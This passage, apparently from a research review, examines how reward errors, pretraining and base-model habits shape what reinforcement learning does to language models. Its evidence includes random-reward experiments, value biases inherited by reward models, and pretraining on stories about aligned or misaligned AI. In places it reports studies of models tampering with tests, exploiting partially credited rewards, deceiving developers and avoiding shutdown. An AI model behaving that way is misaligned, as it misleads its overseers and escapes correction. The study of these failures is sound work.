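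A coin-toss reward has J = 0, so the one-prompt equation predicts random drift. This holds even though many of the rewarded answers were right, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so penalises the unrewarded answers. If most of the answers rewarded by a coin toss are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's habits before training. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 90%. The researchers also got much of the gain without any training by forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy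 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

They also tried rewarding every response that contained the word "python", which improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. Writing code suited these questions but not Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, where a similar error caused a collapse.

The gains from random rewards mostly didn't carry over to other models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains shrank on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ends. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better.

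### Memorised answers, clipping or a capable model?

One explanation is that the model's pretraining data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

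The researchers then generated a benchmark of random arithmetic expressions that no pretraining data could contain. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this benchmark, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. The base model scored much worse with the official chat template than without it, and training largely closed that gap.

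This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates what random rewards can do for Qwen, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect, because the clean benchmark also changed the task. Long arithmetic may not use any helpful habit that training could strengthen, such as a better way to set out a word problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, proposing that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

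Memorisation doesn't explain how random rewards could strengthen any behaviour. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. If one update can raise a token's probability by at most 20% of its previous value, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% has a limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Under random rewards, this asymmetry slightly favours tokens that are already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, 650 steps of training didn't reproduce the gain, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

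Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They conclude that clipping makes the policy's output less random but doesn't provide a useful learning signal.

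Their own explanation is that capable models lose less from misplaced rewards. If n of G responses are right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right responses by n(G − n)/G on average. In a group of 16, that loss is 4 when half the responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would give the right responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however capable the model is. The argument can explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why the model improves.

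Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. Memorisation could still explain these gains, because they report that both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Newer experiments avoid the test-set problem by using synthetic questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 7B's development on generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main pretraining phase, the model answered 2.5% correctly. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. The next phase, mid-training, uses a curated mixture with more task-focused data. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy before reward training was 13.5%, and random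 rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

Individual runs varied widely around that average. Four of the eight reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others account for little of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A developer couldn't rely on random rewards, since identifying the runs that happened to improve requires the correct answers that the reward left out.

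In one control, they trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. With the other set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. So the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains. In a second control, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Training can apparently make a model better at using skills it already has, even when it has no real problem to solve and the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

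Random rewards can also destroy skills. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 maths prompts. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its general knowledge and instruction following changed by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 varied prompts, its maths accuracy, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on narrow maths prompts, but with broad prompts it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another.

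The mechanism is still disputed, but in each of these explanations the improvement comes from something the base model already had, whether stored answers, a coding habit or general skill. A faulty reward can therefore appear to work because of the model it was tested on.

### Changing the starting probability on purpose

Comparisons between model families can't isolate the effect of starting probability, because the families differ in many other ways. Clay and colleagues changed that probability directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". Before reward training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation in 10,000 samples.

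| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Boosted: before | Boosted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. The unmodified version of the largest model also stayed at zero, because it never produced the quotation and so never earned the reward. Qwen2-7B, by contrast, went from 3.52% to 99.9%. At βR = 5 the ceiling would have been 84%, so a starting probability of a few percent gives little protection against strong optimisation.

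These models earned the reward only for the complete quotation. With partial credit for text close to it, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. The difference was larger on a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, while training with a judge that gave credit for each of five steps towards the known solution raised it to 92.2%.

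If the judge gives some credit for each step towards an exploit, training can lead the policy to it even if the policy would never have found the complete exploit by chance. The one-in-a-million argument assumes the policy must find the whole exploit at once, so it fails if the reward gives this partial credit and training continues long enough.

### Different rewards, similar changes

If the base model mostly determines the outcome, policies trained on different rewards should resemble one another. Hamidieh and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-0.6B on different rule-based rewards, such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. For each copy, they measured how much more or less likely it had made a shared set of responses:

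φ(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)

The formula for the best policy sets φ equal to β·r minus a constant for each prompt. If every copy had reached its optimum, the 20 sets of changes would therefore vary along as many effective directions as the 20 rewards. They varied along only about half as many, even though the changes to the models' internal weights had almost nothing in common.

The researchers suggest that the base model may offer only a few directions that are easy to amplify, and also that different rewards may encourage some of the same useful behaviours. Either way, a policy doesn't reproduce every detail of its reward. Some errors in the reward may therefore have little effect, while several different errors may all push the policy towards the same easily amplified behaviour.

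The reward still matters. Hamidieh and colleagues tried to predict each policy by combining the policies trained on other rewards, after first estimating whether those policies covered the new reward. Of the 23 predictions for rewards they estimated were covered, 3 failed on both of the paper's measures, recovering less than half of the reward gain and ending no closer to the real policy than the base model was. Of the 27 predictions for the other rewards, 15 failed on both measures. Many rewards therefore move the policy in a direction of their own. The researchers haven't tested whether the method predicts rare failures, which are the kind of change a reward error might cause.

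In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of pretraining through a whole training pipeline. They used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reward training. The rank correlation was 0.93 after a little reward training and 0.99 after a lot, so more reward training didn't erase the differences between the base models. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These correlations come from base models trained with the same accurate reward, so they don't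 show how much a worse reward would have hurt performance.

The individual moves are more informative about errors. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. The verifier made no mistakes here, so the base model's tendencies can produce errors even when the reward is accurate.

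### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The third view would be stronger if reward training could only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Shen and colleagues cite evidence for this from Yue and colleagues, who compared models by *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up with or overtook them when k was large.

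Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 26% to about 48%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, while the trained model has only a 10% chance on the second. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. In the chess experiments, reward training likewise improved results with one attempt much more than results with sixteen. For the larger models, results with sixteen attempts stayed flat or fell slightly.

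Shen and colleagues cite two papers on the other side. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning combines pretrained skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also supports this side. On its clean arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by its base model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with the same rewards didn't.

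Clay and colleagues argue that the apparent limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, and their AIME result partly supports this. But the model already solved that problem 3.9% of the time, so it had about an even chance of solving it at least once in 17 attempts. The copy trained to avoid the answer started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit, although it learned some of the steps. The judge also had the solution, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

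Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. A model that samples often enough could always find a chess move with a probability of 4%, but a player who never chose that move and now does has still improved in a way that matters. Combining familiar steps into a solution the model would almost never have produced is a stronger case, and the clean arithmetic results suggest that this happens. That benchmark also gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. The evidence therefore suggests that a reward given only for complete success mostly strengthens what the model already does, while a detailed and accurate reward can extend what it can do.

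A model's current performance is also a poor guide to how much training can improve it. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

### Which errors the policy will find

Whether a reward error is harmless depends on the base model as well as on the judge. At βR = 5, an error that gives full marks to one habit and nothing to other responses raises that habit to 89% of responses if it starts at 5%, but only to 0.015% if it starts at one in a million. A reward that was safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for its successor if the successor starts with the habit more often.

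In the test tampering that Gupta and Joshi describe, for example, both models that began tampering after training on a few examples of it were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B tampered little or not at all. A more capable model can also write more kinds of response, including more that the judge scores wrongly.

The filter also passes bad behaviour as readily as good. Human text contains plenty of flattery, padding and confident error, so the base model often already has the habits that a flawed judge is likely to overrate. Since developers usually build reward models from pretrained models, pretraining may influence the scores as well as the responses.

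Developers can look for such habits before training by sampling from the base model, but sampling can miss rare ones. If a habit doesn't appear in 3,000 responses, its frequency could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Training could raise that frequency to 13% at βR = 5 and to 96% at βR = 10.

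## Do a model's values come from pretraining or from the reward chain?

Most of the evidence for the third view so far concerns ability. Values are a harder test of that view, because developers use reward training largely to instil them. A model's values here are what it tends to favour when more than one answer would be acceptable.

Pretraining can influence a model's values through the reward model as well as the policy, since both usually start as pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original pretrained model still influences the reward model's scores.

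### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any response, even a single word. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the best and worst one-token answers with certainty, whereas sampling might miss them. In earlier work with this method, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

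Christian and colleagues then examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They grouped the answers using a dictionary that psychologists had validated. It separates *agency* words, which concern individual goals (success, skill), from *communion* words, which concern relationships (love, friends).

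When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests a real difference in values, since a reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would rank them highly both times. The two families also ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity differently, but that pattern did not reverse, so it is weaker evidence of a difference in values.

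The families still have a lot in common. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

### Tracing the contrast to the pretrained models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built on should show it too. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same contrast, with the same reversal for negative questions.

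They also asked what reward would turn one model into the other. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward that would turn any model π₁ into another model π₂:

r(x,y) = (1/β) · log[π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

This ratio can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would write. The researchers therefore dropped the constants and weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. For example, if Llama answers "Freedom" 50% of the time and Gemma 10%, the weighted score is 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48.

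Of more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. These models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size, so larger models don't seem to be converging on this question.

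### Same comparisons, different starting models

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings.

When the Gemma-based and Llama-based models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the final gap, and it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference.

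A large developer could collect that much data, since the dataset for Constitutional AI held about 318,000 comparisons. But more data may not always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training, even at the largest amount of data tested. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, although their training method is designed to preserve features of the base model.

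These experiments have several limits. The trained models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have kept the scores closer to their starting point. Most of the answers were one word long, although earlier tests with longer responses gave similar results. The researchers didn't train policies against these reward models, so they haven't shown how much of the difference would reach users.

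The gap is still clear evidence of a source of error other than the raters. If the comparisons had determined how to rank love and freedom, both reward models would have learned the same ranking. The comparisons probably contained little information about how to rank the two, and each model kept much of the ranking it started with.

### When several stages share a leaning

A shared pretrained model can affect the final policy twice, through the policy's starting probabilities and through the reward. Suppose the base policy is twice as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and the designers consider both equally good. With an unbiased reward, training leaves the odds at 2 to 1. Now suppose the reward model is built from the same pretrained model and keeps a fifth of its preference for "Love", measured in log-odds. Training then raises the odds to 4 to 1 at β = 5 and 8 to 1 at β = 10. The algebra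 is the same as for raters who prefer familiar text, but this effect can occur even when the raters are neutral. The one-fifth is an invented figure, because Christian and colleagues mainly compared rankings and didn't estimate this share.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the base model already has the leaning. A reward model from another family could offset it, as a Gemma-based one might for a Llama policy. But pairing a Gemma policy with a Qwen-based reward model would combine two preferences for communion.

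An AI judge adds another stage that may share the leaning, most obviously when the same network both answers and judges, as in DeepSeek-V4. The more pretraining determines a model's values, the more likely the stages are to share biases, and the weaker the case that their errors cancel. The third view therefore partly supports the second.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when the models were individually more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share that both accept is

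p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. They would both accept 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.36, and 8.2% if ρ = 0.26.

The study covered 15 open models from five families. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge's accuracy can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

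Models can make correlated errors for reasons other than shared pretraining. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made mistakes in the same places. Shared training could explain this, but so could overly literal reading, unstated conventions in the rubrics or disagreement among the human raters. The love-and-freedom experiments provide more direct evidence of inheritance from pretraining, because the researchers changed the starting model while keeping the comparisons fixed.

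### Which phase of training sets a model's values?

The reward model's leaning matters less if reward training changes the policy's values only slightly. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this with questions about tact. In one, a person asks an expert how their cake tasted, and the expert privately gives it few stars. The model chooses a reply such as "amazing" or "not terrible". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

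The study compared eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (PPO and DPO). DPO, or direct preference optimisation, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, and this difference persisted with both datasets and both algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness.

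Unlike the other measures, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project ended near 0.7 under PPO for every combination of model and dataset. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which may explain the convergence. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, so Murthy and colleagues can't attribute the lasting differences to pretraining alone.

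*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) started from purely pretrained Llama and Qwen models and traced their positions on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

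Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, although on climate change PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 27. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the comparisons provided little signal for changing the models' positions.

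To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of response pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the chosen responses matched the fine-tuned model's existing tendency on immigration, DPO increased support by 53 points. When they opposed that tendency, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward the position they took. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points, but it moved the model further when the KL penalty was weaker. Reward training can therefore change a model's positions if the compared responses take different positions and the KL penalty is weak enough.

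Google's models show a similar pattern at a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The production versions had also been through reinforcement learning, yet the two behaved very similarly in tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families. It might also mean that Gemini's safety-related reinforcement learning was weak, as a commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected.

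These results suggest that a model's values come more from the base policy than from the reward, but they don't show that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples can also carry the effects of earlier rewards, as OpenAI suspects happened with its goblins. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made their models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. That tendency may have come from GPT-3.5's own reward training.

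Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. The study covered three traits of fine-tuned Gemini models, including expressing negative emotion and being confused about the date.

### Planting a disposition before post-training

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers have to change its data and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions,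 one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first row may partly reflect models with no clear preference. That can't explain the result in the last row, which also held in scenarios that the documents didn't cover.

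All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged text. The effect of the bad stories did not last, and after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one with unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

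The post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception by AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a harder test. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained two copies on 340 million tokens of the same good or bad stories. A third copy got no stories. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

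On the two-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most chat tests, which covered deception and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, the copies with good and bad stories did about equally well. In one test the copy with bad stories behaved better. In agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the stories on both kinds of test, and it improved behaviour on nearly all the chat tests even though the rewards didn't target alignment.

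This is the clearest case of post-training outweighing an earlier disposition, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found a lasting effect on questions that resembled the stories. OpenAI found that the effect didn't extend to more realistic tasks, which Tice and colleagues hadn't tested. The stories were also added after the model had finished ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can erase what a model learned from trillions of tokens.

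The evidence on timing is mixed. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good stories in only the last 1% of training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder et al., 2026) reports that values introduced from the start held better than values added at the end, and that this advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

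Late additions can also fade without any training against them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on question-and-answer examples scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

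### How much behaviour does pretraining settle?

Nobody has measured what share of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining, and the answer would depend on which behaviours were counted. The evidence for the third view is strongest for values that the training comparisons rarely address, such as how to rank love and freedom. The starting model's leaning on these values can survive tens of thousands of comparisons.

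The evidence that a model's values come from pretraining is weaker for its positions on political and moral questions. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on two ordinary datasets produced clearly different positions, and training on comparisons between responses that took different positions could change them again. These positions are often in place before reward training begins, but that doesn't mean pretraining determined them.

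A model's tone, refusals, flattery and verbal habits come mostly from the reward chain, not from pretraining. These features often differ between the responses that raters compare, so the reward can act on them directly. A single round of changes to GPT-4o's post-training made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Post-training also has broader effects. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, although the differences were small on average.

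A reward, whether mistaken or accurate, will therefore have little effect on a value that the comparisons barely touch. If pretraining left the model with a bad leaning on that value, collecting more comparisons of the usual kind may not remove it. The DPO results suggest that developers need pairs of responses that differ in the value itself. Training reward models from several starting models on the same data can help to find such values, because disagreements between their scores reveal inherited leanings, except those that all the starting models share.
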